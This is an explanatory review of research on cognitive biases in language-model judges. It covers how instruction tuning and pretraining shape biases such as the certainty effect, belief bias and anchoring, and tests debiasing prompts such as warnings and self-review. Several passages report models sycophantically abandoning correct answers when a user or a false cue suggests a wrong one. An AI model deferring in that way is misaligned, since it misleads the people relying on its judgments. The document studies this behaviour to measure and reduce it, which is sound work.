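Developers commonly check a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with human annotators. A judge can score higher on this check by sharing the annotators' mistakes. Suppose 30% of the answers in a test set are wrong but confidently written, and the annotators mark all of them correct because of the tone but judge the rest accurately. A judge that makes the same mistakes will agree with the annotators on 100% of the answers, while a judge that makes no mistakes will agree on only 70%.

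Real annotators are less predictable than that, but wording does affect them. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgments about whether claims were true. Some claims kept their original wording, while others had been rewritten to sound, for example, authoritative, prestigious or widely accepted. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims, but had no reliable effect on true ones. (The results don't show that prestige made false claims more convincing, because on familiar topics people also accepted false claims in their original wording more often than chance.)

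That experiment included only people. A direct test would give annotators and a model judge the same answers, with and without a misleading cue, and compare how much the cue changed each one's verdicts. It would also need answers whose quality is known independently of the annotators and the model.

Lior and colleagues had no true scores for the reviews in their study. One text says that childhood abuse causes terrible trauma but also provides a chance for resilience and growth. All five annotators called it positive overall, and GPT-5-mini called it negative. Under the usual measure, agreement with human raters, this counts against the model, though many readers would agree with its rating. Rilke and Sliwka could check which ratings were accurate because they had the workers' true scores. Without those, GPT-5-mini's lower ratings in the bonus condition would have looked like harshness.

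## Training comparisons: whether instruction tuning strengthens the biases

The biases that Cheung and colleagues found in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in its base model, probably came from the later training. Itzhak and colleagues had already claimed more broadly, in *Instructed to Bias*, that instruction tuning and training on human feedback create human-like biases or strengthen existing ones. If they are right, developers might be able to fix a biased judge by changing its tuning data. That would cost far less than repeating pretraining, the initial training on text that produces a base model.

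### Three biases before and after tuning

Itzhak and colleagues compared base models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families with their tuned versions. One of their tests measures the certainty effect. In the control, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000. People tend to take the chance of $4,000 in the control and the guaranteed $3,000 in the treatment.

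Preferring a guaranteed prize can be ordinary caution, but switching in this way is inconsistent, because the treatment simply multiplies both chances by four. If u is how much a person values a prize, choosing the $4,000 gamble in the control means that

0.20 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives

0.80 × u($4,000) > u($3,000)

Anyone who weighs prizes by their probability should therefore take the gamble in the treatment too, however cautious they are.

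The decoy effect is the one in the phone example, where adding an inferior third phone makes one of the original two more popular. The test gives two scores, because the phone that benefits can be the cheaper or the more expensive one. For belief bias, the researchers compared syllogisms about real things with syllogisms about invented ones, such as "zint" and "thade". The score is how much more accurate the model is when ordinary beliefs point to the right answer. (A model that simply reads familiar words better than invented ones would also get a positive score.)

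The table shows the scores for each base model and its tuned version. GPT-3's tuned version is davinci-003, the last one in the comparison.

| Test | GPT-3 base | GPT-3 tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned | Mistral base | Mistral tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
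| Decoy effect, cheaper option | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, expensive option | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias increased after instruction tuning in all three model families, although T5's increase on the certainty effect could be due to chance. The results for the decoy effect are mixed. Tuned T5 scored −0.18 for the expensive option because it already chose that option almost every time in the control, so the decoy could only draw choices away from it.

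The biases didn't increase steadily across OpenAI's models either. When each prompt included one solved example, GPT-4 scored lower than davinci-003 on the certainty effect (0.20 vs. 0.43) but higher on the decoy effect for the expensive option (0.38 vs. 0.00). OpenAI had not published enough about how it trained these models to explain the differences.

### What a score of zero means for a base model

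According to Itzhak and colleagues, base GPT-3 chose the last option in the decoy test almost every time, whatever the options were. That habit alone would produce its decoy scores. The researchers used every order of the options, so the target comes last in half of the control prompts, which have two options, and in a third of the treatment prompts, which have three. A model that always picks the last option therefore scores

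1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17

which is almost exactly what base GPT-3 scored. The certainty test has two options in both versions, so the same habit would give 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which again matches. A model that guessed at random would get the same scores. These figures therefore don't show that base GPT-3 was free of the biases, only that it probably wasn't weighing the options at all.

A model that ignores only some of the questions has a milder version of this problem. Suppose that a model responds to the content of a question on a share e of the prompts, and otherwise guesses in the same way in the control and the treatment. If both versions have the same number of options, then:

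measured bias score = e × (bias score on the prompts it responds to)

A model with an underlying score of 0.60 would have a measured score of 0.03 if it responded to 5% of the prompts, and 0.54 if it responded to 90%. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to questions, so it could greatly raise the measured score without changing the underlying one.

The researchers extracted answers differently from base and tuned models, which adds to the uncertainty. For base models, they took the most likely option, a method that always produces an answer, even if the model couldn't interpret the question. They also corrected the base models' answers for any general preference for particular options, though this correction made little difference in small trials on tuned models.

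Itzhak and colleagues also showed the models solved examples of unrelated choices, such as between a white shirt and a black one. With these examples, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29 without them. So tuning was not necessary for the bias, at least in Mistral. The other base models' scores stayed low, however. The examples also raised tuned Mistral's score, so it may still have been more biased than base Mistral when both were shown examples.

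### The same models in chat format and in plain text

Two papers from overlapping teams show how much the prompt's format can matter. Both concern cues, which are additions to a prompt that point to a wrong answer without giving real evidence for it. A cue might be a user's remark that the answer is probably B, or a false record that the model chose B earlier.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their tuned versions the same multiple-choice prompts. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without a cue but got wrong when a cue suggested a wrong answer and the model switched to it. Base Llama 3.1 8B switched on 11 questions, and its tuned version switched on about 5,950. In four of the five pairs, the base model switched on at most 4% as many questions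 as the tuned version. The researchers conclude that tuning is largely responsible for this susceptibility to cues.

But a model can switch away from a right answer only if it gives one first. In the later paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that most base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, where special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. They therefore tested six pairs of base and tuned models in both chat format and plain text, which both kinds of model can read. The table shows how often each model switched, counting only questions that both models in the pair got right without the cue.

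| Model | Chat, base | Chat, tuned | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In chat format, tuning seems to create the problem in four of the six models. In plain text, most of the base models follow cues readily, and tuning reduces this in every model except OLMo 2. (The reduction in Gemma 2 2B could be chance. So could OLMo 2's increase, which was no longer significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.)

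The two Qwen base models are exceptions because they can already answer in chat format. The earlier paper suggests this may be because Qwen's developers used instruction-tuned models to write some of the pretraining data. If so, the Qwen base models aren't really untuned controls.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how much tuning a base model needs to follow cues in chat format. They trained base Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none containing a cue, then tested it on prompts that had misled another tuned version of Llama. The newly trained model gave the cued answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a version trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 programming examples had nearly the same effect. The tendency to follow cues was probably already in the base model, and the training probably just taught it to act as an assistant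 in chat format. Such examples can't have taught it to defer to a user's guess about a multiple-choice question.

These results concern cues in multiple-choice tests, not decoys or gambles, so they don't directly refute *Instructed to Bias*. But they show that a base model can seem almost unaffected by a cue that strongly affects it in another format. Any comparison of base and tuned models should therefore report how well the base model performs the task without the biasing feature.

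### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing a model before and after tuning can't show whether a bias comes from the tuning data or from something the model already had. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues separated these possibilities with an experiment they call cross-tuning.

The researchers started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset developers had originally used to tune each one. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, consists of single questions and answers from more than a thousand language tasks, and the researchers cut it to 350,000 examples to match the size of Tulu-2. They tuned each base model on its own dataset, then tuned a fresh copy on the other model's dataset.

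The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the trained weights. They scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases, including the 30 in the management benchmark, and treated each model's 32 scores as a profile. Models tuned on the same dataset should have similar profiles if the tuning data determines the biases, while models built on the same base should have similar profiles if pretraining does.

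One way to compare the two groupings is the silhouette score. For each model, let a be the average distance between its profile and those of the other models in its group, and b the average distance to the models in the other group. Then:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The score is averaged over all the models. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104 and grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, while random groups gave 0.014. A clustering algorithm, given no information about how the models were trained, split them into two groups that scored no higher than the grouping by base model.

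The base model mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. The average distance between models with the same base was only about 11% smaller than between models with different bases. For tuning data, the difference was about 4%. The tuning data did have some influence on the profiles. When the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of average scores, grouping by tuning data also beat chance, though by less than grouping by base model.

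Much of the remaining variation came from the random seeds. The three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, and −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 for the certainty effect. The reversed certainty effect in the original tuned OLMo, which scored −0.13, may therefore be an accident of one training run. Many before-and-after comparisons, including those in *Instructed to Bias*, use a single tuned version of each model. T5's increase from 0.09 to 0.17 could therefore be due to chance, although an increase from 0.00 to 0.67 is too large to explain that way.

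Among the individual biases, belief bias on valid arguments gave the clearest result. All six copies of OLMo had negative scores and all six copies of T5 had positive ones, whichever dataset the researchers used. The size of the bias was less consistent than its sign. The original tuned T5 scored 0.50, but the copies retrained on the same kind of data averaged 0.10.

### How both claims can be true

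Instruction tuning can raise a model's bias score even if pretraining determines how biases differ between tuned models. In the formula above, tuning can raise e, the share of questions the model responds to, while pretraining largely determines the bias in its responses. In that case, changing the tuning data would do less to remove a bias than the comparison of scores before and after tuning suggests.

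OLMo's results fit this explanation. Tuning lowered its certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 and its belief score on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, and raised its belief score on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53. All three scores moved further from zero, so the irrelevant feature influenced the tuned model's answers more in every case. Itzhak and colleagues nevertheless describe the trend as mixed, since two of the scores fell.

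The explanation is still partly a guess. The base models scored close to zero on these tests, so the underlying biases were inferred from what tuned copies had in common rather than observed directly.

"Pretraining" in this experiment also includes more than training text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture too, and any of these differences could produce different profiles. The researchers found the same pattern in six models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral, with a silhouette score of 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by tuning data. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in ten.

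OLMo-7B and T5-11B are also small and old by current standards. After tuning, they answered only about half the questions correctly on a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test. To save computing time, the researchers trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model, so the results may understate how much tuning can change. They also used only instruction data, whereas current judges usually go through at least two more stages. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it tries many answers and gets a reward for good ones, often on problems whose solutions a program can check.

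### Later training stages in newer models

The developers of OLMo have published copies of their newer models from each stage of training, so researchers can follow a bias from one stage to the next. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 3 7B, using 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly. The researchers counted a model as biased on a request if it gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. They then put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the model still gave the same answer.

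The base model was biased on 17.8% of the requests, rising to 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. However, the share of requests on which the model kept its favourite answer when the situation changed rose only slightly over the same training, from 9.8% to 12.6%. Nearly all of the increase in bias came from favourites that depended on the wording of the request.

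Vo and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model's favourites with the base model's. The base model shared 62.3% of the favourites that were most stable under rewording, but only 20.7% of the least stable. So many of the stable preferences come from pretraining, while most of the unstable ones come from later training. Part of the increase after tuning probably reflects less varied answers. If a base model says "monarch" half the time and its tuned version says it 80% of the time, only the tuned version crosses the 65% threshold, even though both favour the same butterfly.

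These preferences aren't human biases in the usual sense, but the effect of cues also increases at the last stage of training. In the later paper, Gupta and colleagues compared models just before and just after reinforcement learning. The effect of a cue on the probability of the wrong answer grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had barely changed.

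The choice of training recipe made a bigger difference than reinforcement learning did. Meta's tuned model and Tulu 3 both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but cues affected Meta's version about 15 points less. Reinforcement learning had increased the effect of cues on Tulu 3 by only 5 to 7.5 points on the same sets of questions. Two judges built on the same base model can therefore differ in how easily they are influenced.

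Two other studies of OLMo suggest that the content of the training data matters more than the training stage. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct developed a bias toward harmless options during preference training, but OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same sequence of stages without developing it. Instruct's preference data consisted of ranked chat replies, while Think's paired a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's.

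*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how OLMo 3 evaluates sources, which is close to what a judge does. The model's ability to distinguish sound methods from incoherent ones improved from 0.44 after instruction tuning to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning, despite a dip after preference training. Its ability to detect fabricated statistics stayed close to zero, at 0.02 to 0.06. The study did not test the base model, so we can't tell whether this weakness began in pretraining or instruction tuning.

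### Training that makes models harder to influence

The effect of tuning also depends on model size. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They pressed each model to give up a right answer, for example by citing an expert or a confident user. Instruction tuning could make small models less robust to this pressure, but it usually made large ones more robust.

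The researchers separate two reasons why a model might resist. One is how strongly it favours the truth to begin with, which they call the truth margin:

truth margin = ln(probability of the true answer ÷ probability of the false answer)

A model's margin is the natural log of the ratio between the probabilities of its preferred answer and the alternative. The model switches answers only when pressure lowers this margin below zero. Suppose the same pressure lowers the margin by 1 in two models. A model that starts at 80% to 20% has a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39, and keeps its answer. A model that starts at 60% to 40% has a margin of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and switches. Counting switches would make the second model look far more biased, although the pressure moved both margins equally.

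De Marez and colleagues found that tuning improved robustness mainly by increasing the truth margin. Among tuned models, larger ones were also less sensitive to the pressure itself, whereas larger base models were slightly more sensitive. A wide margin protects a judge that chooses between two answers. It probably protects a judge that gives a score out of 100 less, because even a small push can move the score by a few points.

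Training for mathematical reasoning may reduce some biases. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles, described either as gains or as losses. Reasoning models mostly chose the gamble with the better average payoff under either description, while conversational models were affected by the description and the order of the options. The description affected the study's 360 human participants less than it affected the conversational models.

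Ge and colleagues also compared related open models. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the other conversational models, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. They concluded that mathematical training was the key difference and that other training stages had little effect. The evidence comes from only three pairs of gambles, where arithmetic identifies the better choice, so the finding may not extend to judging an essay. It does fit the results on the reflection problems, where the human-like mistakes largely disappeared in ChatGPT.

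### Copying biases from a description

Pretraining text contains many examples of people making biased choices and many scientific papers about those choices. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B would copy biased choices described in a prompt.

In one study, researchers told models that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like, since 12 is more than 11. The models then chose between a guaranteed amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 of either. They chose the guaranteed amount more often when it was in the currency people had supposedly preferred. The effect was about as strong as when researchers told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which does show a liking for Tenits because people accepted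 less money to get them.

The models evidently drew a conclusion that the numbers did not support, but the prompt included a statement that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, which suggests that conclusion. The models also copied less when copying meant a lower payoff. In the version with a real preference, copying fell from 37.5% of runs to 17.0% when the guaranteed amount was worth only half as much as the lottery.

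Another study measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A loss-aversion coefficient of 1 means equal weight, and 2 means that losing $5 matters as much as winning $10. The models read the abstract of one of three reviews of research on people, then decided whether to accept a series of bets. GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.79 after the review that reported the strongest loss aversion and 1.04 after the one that reported the weakest, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. When it read the full papers, the coefficients were 1.52 and 1.08. For Qwen, which read only the abstracts, the difference was much smaller, 1.17 against 1.05.

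The models copied the behaviour reported in the papers even though the papers describe it as a bias, and Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could therefore become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the text, so they were partly just following instructions. In a related study without that instruction, the models also copied the reported behaviour of an invented group of people, about equally whether the group had 43 members or 10,583.

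These experiments changed only the prompt, so they show that describing a bias in the prompt can produce it, but not that the models' existing biases came from descriptions in their training text. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same text, leaving the papers on loss aversion out of one copy's training, and compare their bets when the prompt mentions no research.

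## Tests of human debiasing techniques, including longer reasoning

Most developers who use a model judge can't retrain it, but they can change what they ask and show it. Psychologists have tested many such changes on people, and researchers have adapted several for language models. A good remedy should reduce the bias without making the judge less accurate, but a change may do only one of these. For example, a judge that treats every citation as unreliable will no longer reward fake ones, but it will also mark down work with genuine citations.

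### Slowing down

One well-known account of human bias distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this account, biases such as anchoring come from fast thinking, and people can correct them by stopping to think. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, adding up the prices exposes the mistake. If a reasoning model's working is like slow thinking, reasoning models should be less biased than other models, and longer working should reduce their bias further.

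Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested both predictions on 30 items from the management scenarios of *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, five for each of six biases. In each of four model families, Kraishan compared a reasoning model with the same model or a similar one answering directly. The reasoning models had reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). Kraishan ran each prompt ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

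The reasoning models were no less biased than the comparison models. The average size of their bias scores was 0.03 higher, a difference that chance could explain. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as it used more tokens.

However, the models' thinking varied less in length than the limits suggest. Kraishan counted the tokens each model used, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the limit as intended. It averaged 437 tokens when allowed 1,024 and 620 when allowed 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit, and averaged between 1,300 and 1,650 tokens at every limit. The study therefore doesn't show what 10,000 tokens of thinking would do.

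Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.16. Framing scored −0.34, which is odd because the 20 models in the original benchmark study averaged 0.41. Kraishan suggests that training may have overcorrected newer models, giving them the opposite bias. But some of the benchmark's treatment prompts reverse the answer scale, and an error in converting those answers would also flip the sign in every model. The anchoring result is safer because it agrees with the original study.

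Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five anchoring items, and Kraishan contrasts it with longer thinking, which didn't. But the average reduction was only 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points on the items' 0% to 100% scale, compared with an anchoring effect of about 16 points. The result also falls just short of statistical significance (p = .057). Five items are too few for much confidence, because all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

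### Reasoning with something to work out

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They had pairs of models haggle twice over each of 161 items from online listings. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. In another, they also told the buyer about this tactic.

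The table shows how much the high opening raised the final price, as a share of the gap between the seller's and the buyer's target prices. (The figures are converted from the buyer's utility scores.)

| Buyer | Buyer not told | Buyer told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 18% | 0% |

QwQ was less affected by the high opening anchor than Qwen2.5, the model its developers built it from. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it was warned about the tactic. The claim that reasoning reduces anchoring without a warning therefore rests on one pair of models, and QwQ's extra training may have changed more than the length of its reasoning.

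A high opening price is also a bargaining move, so a buyer can resist it by being stubborn. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. The seller opened at $2,850, and GPT-4o, as the buyer, settled at $2,400 even with knowledge of the tactic. In the same role, o1 kept pressing for its target and settled at $1,950. Its lower price may reflect firmer haggling as much as clearer judgment.

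Other research on anchoring is also mixed. Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reports that *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, but that *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT models stayed anchored even when told to reason step by step.

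The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed belief bias in syllogisms, where a model can work out the answer. In one of Jhang's experiments, working through the arithmetic first cut the average error on probability problems from 5.1 percentage points to 0.8. Kraishan's anchoring items, by contrast, ask a manager for an estimate that no calculation can supply, so longer reasoning can do little to improve the answer. A buyer falls somewhere in between, because it at least has a target price to reason from. If this is right, longer reasoning should help a judge more with checking a proof than with marking an essay out of ten.

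### Warnings and second looks

Warning people about a bias often does little to reduce it. Takenami and colleagues cite a study of property appraisals in which knowing about anchoring did not weaken it. The buyers in their own study resisted anchoring somewhat better when told about it, but most still paid more than they would have without the high opening price.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested warnings on three judges and seven biases, mostly with 500 pairs of answers for each bias. One prompt warned the judge about the bias by name before it chose an answer. Another method let the judge choose first, then asked it to check its verdict for signs of the bias and decide again.

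The largest gains were on authority bias. To test it, the researchers had a language model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the right answers plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
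| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Self-review improved accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases. Warnings improved accuracy in 13 combinations and lowered it in seven, by at most 1.8 points. The warning about impressive formatting lowered accuracy slightly for all three judges.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 of the authority pairs. The warning corrected 62 of these and self-review corrected 28. During self-review, the judge typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but concluded that its verdict was unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question. The warning may have worked better because it came before the judge had a verdict to defend. Self-review never changed a right verdict to a wrong one on this test. The warning must have done so about three times, because accuracy was below the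 91.2% that 62 corrections alone would have produced.

Self-review also depends on the prompt naming the biases to look for. When the researchers asked Opus to check for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the authority pairs was 80.8%, only two points higher than with the ordinary prompt. Listing all seven biases, without indicating which one applied, worked as well as naming the right one.

These results can't show whether the judges overcorrected. In the authority test the citations always accompany the wrong answer, so a judge that automatically rejected anything with a citation would score 100%. In real work, good answers often cite sources too. Suppose that a share s of the cited answers are wrong, and that the warning costs Opus x percentage points of accuracy when the cited answer is right. Then:

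change in accuracy = 11.8 × s − x × (1 − s)

If only a quarter of the cited answers are wrong, the warning does more harm than good once x exceeds about 3.9 points. This study doesn't provide enough data to calculate x, but a developer could measure it by also testing pairs in which the right answer has the citation.

Warnings also work less well against some cues than others. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score, it marked a summary down by about as much as it did without that instruction.

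### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have also asked people to list reasons why an anchor, or their own first answer, might be wrong. This tends to weaken anchoring, probably because people otherwise look mainly for evidence that fits the number they have seen.

No published study seems to have tested this technique on a model judge. The closest attempt on models in general is in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, where some prompts gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o two hints instead of one to simulate information from several angles. That remedy is different because the researcher supplies the second view instead of having the model generate it. Two hints that push the answer in opposite directions can also cancel out without the model evaluating either.

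Self-review resembles the human technique of considering the opposite, but the judges in that study looked for signs of bias, not for reasons the other answer might be better. A developer could test the human technique by asking a judge to make the best case for the answer it rejected and then choose again. As a control, the developer should ask the judge to make the best case for the answer it chose and then choose again, because some verdicts will change whenever a judge chooses a second time.

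### Several estimates from one judge

When a person guesses a quantity twice, the average of the two guesses is often more accurate than either. Psychologists call this the crowd within. Averaging works only if the two guesses have different errors, as with a crowd of people, so leaving time between the guesses helps.

Jhang asked six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for five estimates in a single response. The models gave each estimate a weight, and Jhang used the weighted average. Unlike in the human version, the model writes each estimate with the previous ones in view, so the errors in the estimates are unlikely to be independent.

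The effect on anchoring depended on the model. With random anchors, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

Jhang preregistered 45 statistical tests, along with the smallest effects that would matter in practice. Only one effect was clearly larger than its threshold, and it was harmful. In that test, models were told that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 percentage points, probably because no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five lowers the average. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task fell by about 4 points.

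In a follow-up with four models, Jhang separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. One set of problems required combining a base rate with new evidence. A second set described groups by either their success rates or their failure rates and asked for the same overall probability each time. The table gives the average errors in percentage points and the gap between the answers to the two wordings.

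| What the model had to give | Error, base-rate problems | Error, framing problems | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Five estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Five weighted estimates | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for five estimates almost eliminated the framing effect but made answers to the base-rate problems less accurate, so a developer who measured only framing would have concluded that the technique worked.

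Asking for weights raised all three figures by 2 to 4 points. The request must have changed the estimates that the models wrote, because a plain average of the same five estimates gave almost exactly the same errors as the weighted one.

### Natural frequencies

People often neglect base rates when a problem is stated in percentages, and do better when it is stated in counts. Suppose that 10% of essays are plagiarised, and that a detector flags 90% of the plagiarised ones and 10% of the others. Many people would guess that a flagged essay is very probably plagiarised. In counts, 1,000 of every 10,000 essays are plagiarised, and the detector flags 900 of those. It also flags 900 of the other 9,000. So only half of the flagged essays are plagiarised.

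Jhang gave models problems with the same figures as percentages and as counts. The models were already close to the right answer with percentages, so counts could not improve their answers much. Structured problems of this kind are now too easy to test whether counts help models. Using counts also removes some of the arithmetic, so even an improvement would not show that the model had previously neglected the base rate.

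### Asking the question both ways

An obvious remedy for framing is to restate the question in the opposite terms before answering. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) adapts this into a procedure with four model calls. The model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, uses both versions to draft a guideline for answering fairly, and then revises its first answer.

The debiasing technique DeFrame was tested on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions about social stereotypes. In the main benchmark, the model reads a short scenario that mentions people from two groups, then answers a question about them, for example which of them did something wrong. The scenario doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown". DeFrame reduced the average bias score by 93% and the difference in bias between positively and negatively worded questions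 by 92%.

The researchers also added the steps one at a time, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that rewording was not the main reason bias fell. On questions about disability, revising the first answer without any rewording lowered the bias score from 7.0 to 1.5. Adding the guideline lowered it to 0.5, and adding the reworded question lowered it to 0.2. That last step had a larger effect on the gap between the two wordings, which fell from 3.4 to 0.2. On questions about gender and race, it hardly changed the gap.

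These questions also can't detect overcorrection, because "unknown" is always the right answer. A model that always answered "unknown" would look perfectly fair, but would be wrong whenever a scenario did identify the person.

### Interventions from prejudice research

Some psychologists treat prejudice as a habit and teach people ways to break it. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five of these techniques. People learn to replace a stereotype with a fairer interpretation, imagine someone who contradicts it, look for details about the individual, take that individual's perspective, or seek positive contact with members of the group. In the original psychology research, such training reduced implicit racial bias over time.

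Raj and colleagues wrote each intervention as three steps. For perspective-taking, the model adopts the viewpoint of the person being stereotyped, simulates what that person might think or feel, and works this into its answer. The researchers tried putting worked examples in the prompt, training the models on such examples, and having the models use the steps to revise their first answers.

In all three models that Raj and colleagues tested, revision contributed most of the improvement on stereotype benchmarks, while training alone helped only modestly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model they examined most closely, the choice of intervention made little difference. Positive contact was among the most effective interventions, even though it tells the model to recall a good experience with a member of the group, which a model has never had. Together with the DeFrame results, this suggests that much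 of the benefit comes from having the model revise its answer with fairness in mind, regardless of which psychological theory the instructions draw on. Raj and colleagues don't claim that the models reduce bias in the way people do.

They also checked for side effects, which few of these studies do. The models' accuracy on three tests of everyday and scientific reasoning generally stayed at or above its original level. Some rival methods reduced bias about as much but badly damaged reasoning, perhaps because they made the models vague or prone to refusing. These tests measure general reasoning, so they don't show whether a model had become less likely to use relevant facts about a person.

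### Ignoring a cue and never seeing it

Many of these remedies ask a model to disregard something it has already read, which people find very hard to do. In research on hindsight bias, people who know the outcome of an event can't accurately reconstruct what they would have predicted without knowing it, even when told to try. Organisations that need impartial decisions often use blinding instead, keeping the information from the person who decides.

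The difference is easiest to see as a sum:

mark when told to ignore the cue = mark without the cue + pull of the cue − correction

To ignore a cue successfully, a judge has to estimate the cue's effect on its judgment accurately and subtract it. Blinding removes the cue, so the judge has no effect to correct for.

Suppose a famous author's name adds 10 points to half of a judge's essay marks and nothing to the rest. The developer tells the judge to ignore the name, and it then takes 5 points off every essay. Half of the essays are still 5 points too high, and the other half, which had the right marks before, are now 5 points too low. These errors cancel out, so the name has no effect on the average mark and the bias seems to have gone.

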